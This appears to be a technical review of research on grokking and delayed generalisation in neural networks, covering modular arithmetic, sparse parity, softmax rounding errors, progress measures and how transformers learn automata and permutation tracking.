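In ridge regression without weight decay, θ⊥ never shrinks and the model never generalises. In other simple models, generalisation is late even with no decay at all. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study one in which a single core feature determines the label exactly but is very small, equal to ε times the label. The other d features, which they call nuisance features, are pure noise of ordinary size. The prediction is

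u · v · (core feature) + w · (nuisance features),

and training adjusts u, v and the vector w.

The nuisance weights quickly exploit chance correlations with the n training labels. The core grows slowly because its gradient is proportional to ε and, through the product uv, to its own current size. If θ = εuv is the core's contribution to the prediction, with 1 meaning that it accounts for the whole label, then after the fast phase

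dθ/dt ≈ 2ερ · θ(1 − θ), with ρ = 1 − d/n.

The factor ρ is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features can't fit. Solving the equation gives the time to grow from θ₀ to a level δ:

T ≈ 1/(2ερ) · ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))].

With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, 95% test accuracy requires θ to reach about 0.83. Starting from 0.01, that takes roughly 3,100 time units, although the nuisance weights alone can classify nearly all the training examples correctly long before then. The derivation assumes continuous-time training, equal starting values for u and v, and a large sample with a core signal that is weak relative to ρ. In simulations, test accuracy reached its target at times that agreed with the formula.

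Weight decay makes this delay longer. At λ = 0.0001 the predicted time rises to about 3,900, and at λ = 0.001 the model never reaches 95%. The core feature is so small that using it fully requires u and v to be about 10 each. That gives a squared norm of 200, compared with about 9 for the nuisance weights, so weight decay penalises the general solution more heavily.

This is a counterexample to a broad reading of the norm-separation law, which includes a theorem that a delay under weight decay requires the norm to fall. At λ = 0.0001 the norm rises and generalisation is still late. This doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which assumes that the memorising solution leaves no gradient. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the nuisance features can't bring the training loss to zero as long as there are fewer of them than examples, so some gradient always remains for learning the core. With more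 nuisance features than examples, they can fit every label exactly, and test accuracy ends at chance because there is no incentive left to learn the core.

The model keeps one element of a hard search, a weak signal. Gning and Dohmatob were motivated by sparse parity, but they deliberately leave out the problem of finding the relevant bits. The core feature is there from the start, and training only has to increase its weight.

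*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) finds a delay in an even simpler setting, a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent. The two classes are separable, and the best boundary passes through the origin. Late in training, the updates depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary. If one class has many more of these, they pull the bias term b from its correct value of zero to a fixed wrong value.

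The classifier recovers because its weights keep growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while its bias settles to a constant. The boundary's displacement, |b|/‖w‖, then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that logarithm, so halving it requires about the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of 1,000. The classifier can label every training example correctly throughout this time.

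### Rounding errors

Deeper networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay often failed to generalise at all. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these failures, which had made weight decay look essential, to rounding errors.

The final step of such a network is the softmax, which turns its output scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates then align closely with the direction that scales the scores, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. The scores grow until the computer rounds a sum like 1 + e^(−m), where m is the margin of the correct answer, to exactly 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a margin of about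 16.6, when the odds the network assigns to the correct answer are around 16 million to one. The loss and the gradient on the correct answer's score are then exactly zero, and learning stalls.

Replacing the exponential with a function that grows only linearly let the networks grok without weight decay on modular addition, sparse parity and similar tasks, and their weight norms increased substantially as they did. In a separate experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which prevents the network from lowering the loss just by scaling up its weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorisation. That optimiser was given no hint about the solution, so the general algorithm was evidently not hard for it to find.

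The linear replacement changes the loss as well as the rounding, so its success could have come from either change. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, separated the two by computing the original loss accurately. They trained a network without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard code, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the margin reached the rounding threshold. With the corrected code, it kept rising, to 85%. Test accuracy can therefore keep improving long after a network assigns high probability to the correct training answers, even without weight decay.

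These results rule out any account in which the total weight norm must fall before a network can generalise. They still allow a weaker form of norm preference. For networks whose output scales as a power of the weights, earlier theory shows that gradient descent tends to increase the margin relative to the norm, even while both are growing. Training could still favour the general solution because it achieves a larger margin for a given weight norm. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and runaway scaling. In their view, generalisation under weight decay is late because scaling up the scores at first lowers the loss by more than it adds to the weight penalty.

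### Computation in these models

The training objectives in these proofs contain only the error and, where there is weight decay, the squared size of the weights. None includes a penalty on computation.

In the model with nuisance features, the general solution uses one feature (the core feature) instead of 360, so it would take far less computation in a system that could skip the features it doesn't need. Weight decay still favours the nuisance features because their weights are smaller. Training reaches the core feature only because the nuisance features leave some error uncorrected. A solution with fewer active parts is therefore not by itself evidence that training was selecting for less computation.

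A delay by itself also doesn't show that the solution was hard to find, since it can occur in a convex problem with fixed features. A delay that grows as the signal weakens isn't decisive either, because in Gning and Dohmatob's setting the delay grows in proportion to 1/ε with only one useful feature to learn. A delay would be better evidence for a hard search if it grew with the number of candidate combinations while the weight decay, the initial scale and the ease of memorising stayed the same.

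## Sparse-parity and modular-arithmetic runs, seen from outside and inside

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on sparse parity, with fresh examples at every step. Six had two layers, with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units that either were ReLUs or raised their input to the kth power. Eight were single neurons with unusual activation functions, such as a sine wave, that let one neuron represent a parity. The last multiplied k weighted sums of the bits.

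The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered. The experiments combined these sizes with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions, with 25 trials per setting. A trial succeeded if, within 100,000 steps, the network labelled 8,192 new strings without an error. For every combination, at least five of the 25 trials succeeded at one or more of four learning rates. Five of 25 is a low threshold, but training was very reliable with large enough batches. A small transformer and two-layer networks with k hidden units needed batches of at least 16.

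Nearly all the networks went through a plateau. The exceptions were the wider networks with power units, whose error fell steadily from the start. So whether there is a plateau depends on the architecture as well as the task.

### Evidence against blind guessing

Blind guessing would also produce a flat error curve followed by a sudden drop, since the error would not fall until the network happened to find the right subset. Barak and colleagues give four reasons to reject this explanation.

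Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that rose with k. If noise were moving the weights at random, training time should instead grow exponentially with n, because the probability that random weights are close to a solution shrinks exponentially. The observed growth doesn't rule out a more efficient search that guesses only among subsets of size k, which would also need about n^k attempts.

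The spread of finishing times does count against that guesser. It would have the same chance of success at every attempt, so its most likely finishing time would be the first attempt. About 0.7% of its runs, or roughly 7,000 in a million, would finish within a hundredth of the median time. There were no successes near the start in a million trials.

They also restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples and got similar loss curves. Different initial weights gave very different curves. If success depended on lucky examples, the curves would have varied with the examples rather than the initial weights.

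Finally, a guesser's time would follow the same power law at every string length, but the measured times followed a steeper one for longer strings. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift during training, making later gradients less useful than the first ones.

Wider networks provided a further test. If hidden units searched for the correct subset independently, doubling their number should halve the finishing time. With 40 bits and k = 3 there are 9,880 possible subsets, so a network with three million hidden units has about 300 units per subset. In 1,000 runs per setting, the finishing time stopped falling at large widths, and the main benefit of extra units was fewer unusually slow runs. Ordinary random weights therefore don't produce the parallel search that a purpose-built wide network can perform.

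The networks weren't using Gaussian elimination either. Elimination fails when some labels are flipped at random, but networks trained on such labels still reached above-chance accuracy, and sometimes 100%.

### Movement in the weights

According to the Fourier-gap proof, the gradient pushes the relevant weights in a consistent direction from the first step. This matches plots of the individual weights, in which the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau. The loss starts to fall only once they are larger than all the irrelevant ones.

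Barak and colleagues also reduced this to a single number, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

Noise alone would make ρ behave like the largest of n unbiased random walks, but its behavior during the plateau was clearly different. Unlike most progress measures, ρ can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant.

But a progress measure alone is fairly weak evidence of gradual learning. Barak and colleagues define one as any function of the training state that helps to predict the remaining time. A program that tries subsets in a fixed order therefore has one too, the number of subsets it has tried, and only a search with no memory has none. Better evidence is that the weights that grow are the ones the gradient calculation identifies.

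The same task can also produce grokking. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units with repeated passes over a fixed sample. When the sample was large, training and test error fell together. When it was moderately small, the network first fitted the sample and learned the parity much later, and with too few examples it never learned the parity. More weight decay let the network generalise from smaller samples, but too much made training fail altogether. So training on a small fixed sample can add a second delay to the one the search already causes.

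### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, memorisation is possible from the beginning. Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights and gave each number its own arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the symbols indicated that 8 follows 7, so the network had to infer everything from the entries of the table. This makes subtraction modulo 96 and division modulo 97 the same task with the symbols renamed. Subtraction and division modulo 97, a very similar pair, required about the same amount of data.

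The delay depended strongly on the size of the training set. In one task, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives a table of 120 rows and 120 columns. When the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the median time five to eight times longer. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall with smaller sets.

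Search difficulty would predict this, since fewer examples carry a weaker signal, but so would norm preference, since a smaller table can be memorised with smaller weights. Training with weight decay needed less than half as much data as training with most other changes. Weight decay was almost as effective when it pulled the weights toward their random starting values instead of zero, so small weights can explain only part of its benefit.

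For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The accuracy curves don't show whether these networks would have generalised with more time. Power and colleagues saw signs of structure inside trained networks. When they plotted the output weights for modular addition, numbers that differ by 8 formed lines. They did not work out what the networks were computing.

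### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the data) was a single step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

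The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To see how this works, take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. Let each unit be a seventh of a full turn, w = 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Then 3 becomes 154.3° and 6 becomes 308.6°. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines and combines them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).

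This gives (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782), or about −0.22. The matching identity for the sine gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle that represents 2.

The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for all others. Repeating the calculation with twice the angle per unit and adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out more:

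| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 1/7 turn per unit | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with 2/7 turn per unit | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With modulus 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a clear margin requires several frequencies. The trained network used five: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn.

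The evidence that the network computes this way comes largely from ablation, which means deleting part of the computation and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues also projected the activity of the hidden units onto the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss halved when they kept only these directions and rose above that of uniform guessing when they removed them.

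### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training, and they defined two progress measures to do so. For the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the five key frequencies in the output and measured how well that part did alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal should barely affect a network that relies on memory, because a memorised table spreads across all frequencies, but it should make a network that relies on the algorithm much worse.

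In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

A circuit here is the part of the network that carries out a particular computation. During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually switched from memorisation to the algorithm to produce its answers on the training data, although neither training nor test loss changed. Test loss stayed high because the memorising components still added errors on new pairs. It fell when weight decay removed those components.

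Most of the delay is therefore time in which the network is building the algorithm, but what drives this is less clear. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay was responsible. Their networks also didn't generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation, though Prieto and colleagues later traced many failures of this kind to rounding errors. Either slow learning or a preference for small weights could produce the three phases.

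In the runs with enough training pairs, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply only after a number of epochs. These runs had no memorised solution for weight decay to remove, so the remaining delay looks more like the parity plateau.

### Plateaus without visible progress

Some networks grok without any such build-up. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared modular addition with a task based on the Ising model, a simple physics model of a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align at low temperatures and are disordered at high temperatures. They trained a small convolutional network to classify 300 grids of 16 × 16 spins as ordered or disordered.

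The network solved the Ising task by computing the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. Manning-Coe and colleagues could therefore measure its progress by how closely its neurons' activity correlated with the energy. To induce grokking, they multiplied the initial weights by a constant. In modular addition, the neurons became steadily more tuned to single frequencies during the plateau, but in the Ising task the correlation with the energy stayed roughly constant in every layer until the network generalised.

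For much of the Ising plateau, the weights moved almost straight toward zero, as they would under weight decay alone. With smaller initial weights, the same architecture learned the same feature from the same data without the delay. This looks much like the ridge-regression proof, in which the delay is the time it takes to remove large random starting weights. Such a delay is hard to attribute to a difficult search or to the amount of computation needed to calculate the energy.

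A flat progress measure can also mean that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Their adapted version of the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The total movement of the weights levelled off early in training, and the correct pattern appeared in the hidden layer only around the time of generalisation. These measures showed no change during a plateau of several thousand epochs.

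Lin and Wang then saved the network at many points on the plateau. From each point, they changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. In one example run, changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. Starting at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise earlier and weaker weight decay made it generalise later, in proportion to the size of the change. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

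The network had clearly changed in some way that the usual measures missed. Total weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value throughout the plateau, so the change was not a gradual fall in norm. This also makes the delay hard to explain as the time weight decay needs to shrink all the weights. But these results come from selected runs. Of 1,000 networks, only 177 reached 95% test accuracy and 105 had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of those 105.

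### Changing the amount of data

If the algorithm is hard to find because the signal is weak, more data should usually help. But Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found an exception when they trained small transformers to fill in the score tables of the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. The networks generalised in the fewest steps with an intermediate number of examples, and took longer with more. They saw no comparable slowdown with three-digit multiplication.

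To find out why, So and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, the next state is the parity of the two neighbours, so on uniformly random rows neither neighbour alone predicts it. In a small sample, some cells are slightly predictive by chance, but these correlations fade as the sample grows. When the researchers added such correlations to the training data, the networks generalised sooner, even on test rows without them.

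This fits the search-difficulty explanation well. As with the biased bits in sparse parity, a weak clue about part of the answer lets the network learn one piece at a time. This mechanism also explains how a larger, more balanced dataset can slow learning.

The automata also allow a rough test of compute preference. Rule 150 takes the parity of all three cells, which requires two two-input gates, while Rule 110 requires three. Networks learned Rule 110 quickly, but Rule 150 remained difficult to generalise within the training budget. Rule 110 turns a cell on in five of its eight cases, so always guessing "on" beats chance, whereas under Rule 150 knowing only one or two of the cells doesn't help predict the cell's next state. Gate count doesn't measure how much compute a transformer uses, but a preference for small circuits would predict the opposite order.

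Too little data can also make a task look impossible. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights to compute ab + cd modulo 10. None of ten runs generalised when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but with 40% the model learned the task almost perfectly. The amount of data it needed depended mainly on the number of possible answers. With 2,000 examples, raising the modulus from 8 to 10 cut the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to four, while replacing the formula with (a + b)(c + d) changed the count by at most one.

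### Changing the size of the network

Song and Ye (2026) asked in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* when a network memorises before it generalises. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. From experiments with random labels, they estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the table for modulus 113 contains about 43,000 bits, so around 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise it.

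If networks simply preferred to memorise whenever they could, grokking should begin at about that size. In fact, networks with considerably more capacity than they needed generalised without any delay. Consistent grokking began near the size at which a network could fit an equivalent set of random labels in fewer epochs than it took to generalise. Larger networks memorise much faster. If f is the fraction of a network's capacity that the data would fill, the memorisation time was roughly

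T_mem ≈ 12 · e^(11.1f) epochs.

That is about 3,100 epochs for f = 0.5 and 37 for f = 0.1. As network size increased, the time to generalise fell less steeply than the time to memorise, so large networks memorise first.

Song and Ye also used fitted curves to predict that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. For moduli 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. The match isn't exact, because the point where the two times cross differs systematically from the true onset of grokking, and the measured time to generalise may include some memorisation.

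The memorising solution thus seems to appear first when the network reaches it sooner, not simply because it is available. This is evidence against a general preference for memorisation, whether because it takes little computation or for any other reason. A preference for small weights could still contribute, since a network near its capacity may need large weights to memorise.

### Tables small enough to check completely

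Researchers can test every possible input in these small tasks. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) used such exhaustive testing to check which findings hold for larger networks. Ootani fixed the predictions in advance and trained transformers with 12,000, one million and 50 million weights on the same tables of 100 entries.

One set of tests calculated the best accuracy any learner could achieve from a given training set. If every example with a particular symbol in one position is missing, a learner can't work out from the training data what that symbol means there. The maximum test accuracy is 100% with no rows of an addition table left out, and falls to 71%, 43% and 14% with one, two and three rows left out. None of 144 runs significantly exceeded its limit. A network that has not generalised may therefore lack information, in which case further search would not help.

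In ordinary addition, a symbol represents the same number on either side of the plus sign. In a second set of tests, Ootani introduced a controlled amount of mismatch between the two sides while keeping the frequency of each symbol the same. Networks of all three sizes generalised later as the mismatch increased, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. The mismatch hurt larger networks more. At a moderate level, 7 of 12 small networks generalised within 15,000 epochs, but none of the 50-million-weight networks did. Lower learning rates and three times as many epochs barely helped the largest networks.

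This agrees with Power and colleagues' observation that symmetric operations tend to need less data. When both sides use the same code, the network needs only one representation of each symbol. Otherwise it has to learn two. Learning two codes is a harder search, but using them might also take slightly more computation, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect of weight decay was less stable. In an earlier experiment, very strong weight decay prevented grokking. This did not recur over the same range of weight decay when even the smallest networks started from random weights instead of a pretrained model. But with the weakest weight decay, the success rate fell from 10 of 12 to 1 of 12 as the networks grew. Conclusions about norm preference from one network size and training procedure may therefore not apply to another.

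### How reliable are the measurements?

A single run is weak evidence in this field. In the earlier study, Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. For 49 of 300 random seeds, this changed whether the network generalised. Switching from a processor to a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. Neither change had much effect on the overall success rate. Single runs had suggested that the graphics card suppresses grokking and that one task was too hard for the model, but neither conclusion held up when the runs were repeated.

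Ootani found four apparent violations of the accuracy limits when using each run's best test score instead of its final one. But with around 150 evaluations on only 30 test entries, some high scores occur by luck.

Measurements inside the network also depend on when researchers take them. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) examines effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent its input symbols. Some researchers read low rank as a sign of a simple solution. When the networks generalised, the rank was three to five times its final value in those without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. It typically took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weight norm had ranks of about 46 and 48 when test accuracy rose, but ended at 42 and 12.

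So a simpler representation can arrive well after the network has generalised, and when it does, it can't have caused the rise in accuracy. But Truong cites a study in which the frequencies in different parts of a network aligned about 1,700 training steps before grokking. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, reduced the share of compression complete at the moment of grokking from 87% to 25%. The order of events therefore depends on the measure and the architecture.

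Most progress measures also require knowing the finished mechanism. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out, researchers usually derive the measures from that mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues, for example, use a restricted loss that tracks only the five frequencies the network ended up using, so it would miss a frequency that grew for a while and then disappeared. The measure is also specific to modular addition, and they say they can't use it to predict when the network will generalise.

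*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress on parity, modular addition and related tasks without any prior analysis of the solution. Researchers may therefore be able to detect such progress on a new task. However, the measures are harder to interpret because they don't identify the algorithm that is forming.

### Which solution is cheaper?

Neither task has an alternative solution that a preference for low compute would clearly favour. In sparse parity with fresh examples, no low-compute heuristic beats chance. With a fixed training set, the network can memorise instead, as in modular addition, but memorising doesn't clearly take less compute.

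A conventional computer could look up a stored sum in one step, which is faster than calculating it from sines and cosines, as the general algorithm does. A transformer does the same amount of work with either method. If it could skip the parts it doesn't need, though, the general algorithm might well take less computation, because ten directions in the hidden layer are enough for all 12,769 sums, while a memorised table has to store thousands of unrelated answers. A preference for less computation would therefore either delay the general algorithm or speed up its discovery, depending on how computation is measured.

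These tasks also can't show whether training favors shallow solutions over deep ones, because neither needs a long chain of steps. One transformer layer is enough for the addition, and two ordinary layers are enough for the parity. The closest test is an experiment by Barak and colleagues with a deeper network of squaring units. No single layer in it can represent a parity of more than two bits, so the network has to build a four-bit parity from two-bit ones. Training all the layers together succeeded, although training them one at a time can't beat chance. But this composition has only two stages, however long the input is.

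## Tasks with a step-by-step solution: what transformers learn, and when

Many tasks have an obvious solution that works through the input one step at a time, such as following a list of moves on a board. When a trained transformer solves such a task in parallel instead, we can only conclude that training favours shallow computation if the step-by-step solution was representable (it fits into the network's layers), reachable (gradient descent can find it in the time available) and rewarded (it lowers the training loss at least as much as the parallel one). Most experiments don't meet all three conditions.

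### Finite automata

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate 19 finite automata, simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input either changes the state or leaves it the same. A parity counter, for example, has two states. Other automata in the study tracked a position in a short corridor, nested brackets or the order of five objects. Each sequence had 100 inputs, and the network had to predict the state after each one. Training used at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so memorising them couldn't help.

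A transformer that worked step by step would need 100 layers for this. Liu and colleagues prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is always enough. In their construction, each position first combines its own input with the one before it. In the next layer it adds the result from two positions back, then from four back, and so on. For the running parity of eight bits, this takes three layers:

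| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 (parity of the last 2 bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 (parity of the last 4 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 (parity of the last 8 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After layer 2, for example, position 8 holds the parity of bits 5 to 8 and position 4 holds the parity of bits 1 to 4. Both are 1, so the parity of the whole string is 0. Seven such layers cover 128 inputs, which is more than the task needs.

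Other automata work the same way, except that each position stores a function instead of a bit. The function maps each possible starting state to the state the automaton would reach after a given stretch of inputs. The network can then combine two neighbouring stretches by applying one function after the other, before it has computed the starting state of either.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't grow with the input length. Two layers are enough to track movement along a corridor. But no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track rearrangements of five objects at every input length, unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

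Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers, 20 times per setting. For every automaton, the best run at some depth got more than 99% of the states right. The table gives the accuracy of the best run and of the median run, in per cent, for four of the tasks:

| Task | 2 layers | 7 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 84.8 | 100 / 90.4 |
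| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Five objects, all rearrangements | 11.8 / 11.0 | 32.8 / 29.4 | 99.3 / 91.2 |

More complex automata generally needed more layers, but the theory doesn't predict the exact order. The even rearrangements of four objects needed ten layers despite having a known fixed-depth solution, while seven were enough for the even rearrangements of five objects, which have no known fixed-depth solution. The gap between the best and median runs also shows that having enough layers doesn't guarantee success. Two layers can compute parity almost perfectly, yet the median run with 12 layers reached only 86.4% accuracy. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising.

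The amount of computation doesn't explain which tasks were hardest to learn either. With four layers, the median run reached 99.5% for counting modulo 5 and 99.7% for counting modulo 7, but only 80.9% for parity and 64.2% for counting modulo 4. All four can be solved the same way, by adding everything up and taking the remainder. The larger moduli have more informative labels, though, and Liu and colleagues note that they did not control for this.

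None of these networks learned to process the sequence one input per layer, but they couldn't have, because they had only 16 layers for 100 inputs. To cover the whole sequence in order, each layer would have to process about seven inputs at once, which is already a partial shortcut. So the experiment shows that gradient descent can find shortcuts, but not whether it prefers them to the sequential solution.

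*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why this limit applies to any ordinary transformer. Information flows only upward through the layers, so a state that depends on the previous one has to be represented in a higher layer, and a long enough sequence uses up all the layers. Mozer and colleagues also note that the proofs about logarithmic depth concern which solutions exist, not which ones a network can learn.

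### Unusual counts and longer strings

A network that adds up the ones and then checks whether the total is even has to learn the answer for each total separately, so it should fail on totals that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on strings of 40 random bits, about half of them ones. Only about one string in eleven million has 36 or more ones. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the proportion of ones, and it fell further for more unusual counts. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one input at a time and updates a stored state, made no mistakes.

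The transformers also failed on strings longer than 40 bits, whereas the LSTM was still perfect at 128. This was partly because they had not been trained on the later position numbers. Shifting the positions at random during training made the results better but not perfect. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that transformers learn such tasks fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need far more data to cover several lengths. Unlike recurrent networks, they tend to learn a separate solution for each length.

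The shortcut was nearly perfect on strings like those in training, and the loss measured only performance on such strings, so these failures don't mean that it was inferior on the training task.

A scratchpad removes the limit on depth because the network writes down each state and reads it back before predicting the next one. For parity, each prediction then takes a single small operation, combining the last state with the current bit. But Liu and colleagues found that a scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings. Their explanation is that the network can ignore the written states and count all the ones as before. When they also biased attention toward nearby tokens, the network learned the step-by-step solution and handled both unusual numbers of ones and longer strings.

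With the scratchpad, the network could represent the sequential solution, which would have fitted the training data as well as the shortcut. The sequential solution also needed less computation per prediction, because it used two tokens instead of the whole string. If the network did keep counting, then a preference for less computation per prediction did not determine which solution it learned. However, the evidence for counting is the failure on longer strings, and a network that used the last written state but found it by its exact position would fail on them too.

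### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Researchers have to look inside a transformer to find out which algorithm it has learned. Li, Guo and Andreas did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) for transformers that track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers.

They worked out in advance what each algorithm would look like inside the network. If the network worked step by step, the order after t moves would first appear at layer t, so each layer would make the order readable at one more position. If it combined neighbouring stretches in pairs, as in the parity table above, the number of readable positions would double with each layer. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the hidden activity at each layer. They also replaced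 parts of that activity with activity from a different sequence to see which parts affected the answer.

The number of readable positions roughly doubled from layer to layer. All the networks examined used some version of pairwise combination, and none worked step by step. A 12-layer network again could not represent the step-by-step solution over the whole sequence of 100 moves.

For three objects, though, two solutions do fit and can be usefully compared. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, a swap or a combination of the two. A network can therefore track the parity of the swaps and a count of the rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of any rotation that follows an odd number of swaps. This takes a fixed number of layers regardless of sequence length, while combining moves in pairs takes about seven rounds for 100 moves. Li and colleagues found no network that used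 the fixed-depth method throughout. A strong preference for shallow computation should have produced one, unless gradient descent couldn't find the method.

Some networks computed the parity of the swaps in their early layers and worked out the rest by pairwise combination. They first learned to predict the parity over the full length of the sequence, which for three objects narrows six possible orders down to three. They learned the order itself only after that. The other networks learned to predict both together, typically reached a low loss sooner and did better on longer sequences. So parity, which takes little computation, came first in some runs, but it stayed in the final algorithm and did not speed up learning overall.

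Which version a network learned depended mainly on the architecture and the starting weights, and hardly on size. Pythia models usually learned plain pairwise combination if they had already been trained on text, and the parity version if they had not. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Changing only the order of the training examples could switch a network from one version to the other, and training it on a suitable task beforehand could also influence which version it learned. A fixed preference for one amount of computation is hard to square with this much variation, since both versions had similar depth and could fit the data.

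### How depth changes the number of neurons needed

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) mathematically studies a more general form of the same problem. A network receives k elements of a group (such as rotations, rearrangements or numbers modulo 11) and has to output their product. Numbers modulo 11 are the simplest case, because their product in the group is their sum modulo 11.

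A network with two layers has to combine all k elements at once. For numbers modulo n, the solution that Marchetti and colleagues construct needs

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋

hidden units, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For n = 11, that is 30 units for two numbers, 480 for five and 28,160 for ten. They prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. In 2,205 training runs, the width at which two-layer networks succeeded followed this formula.

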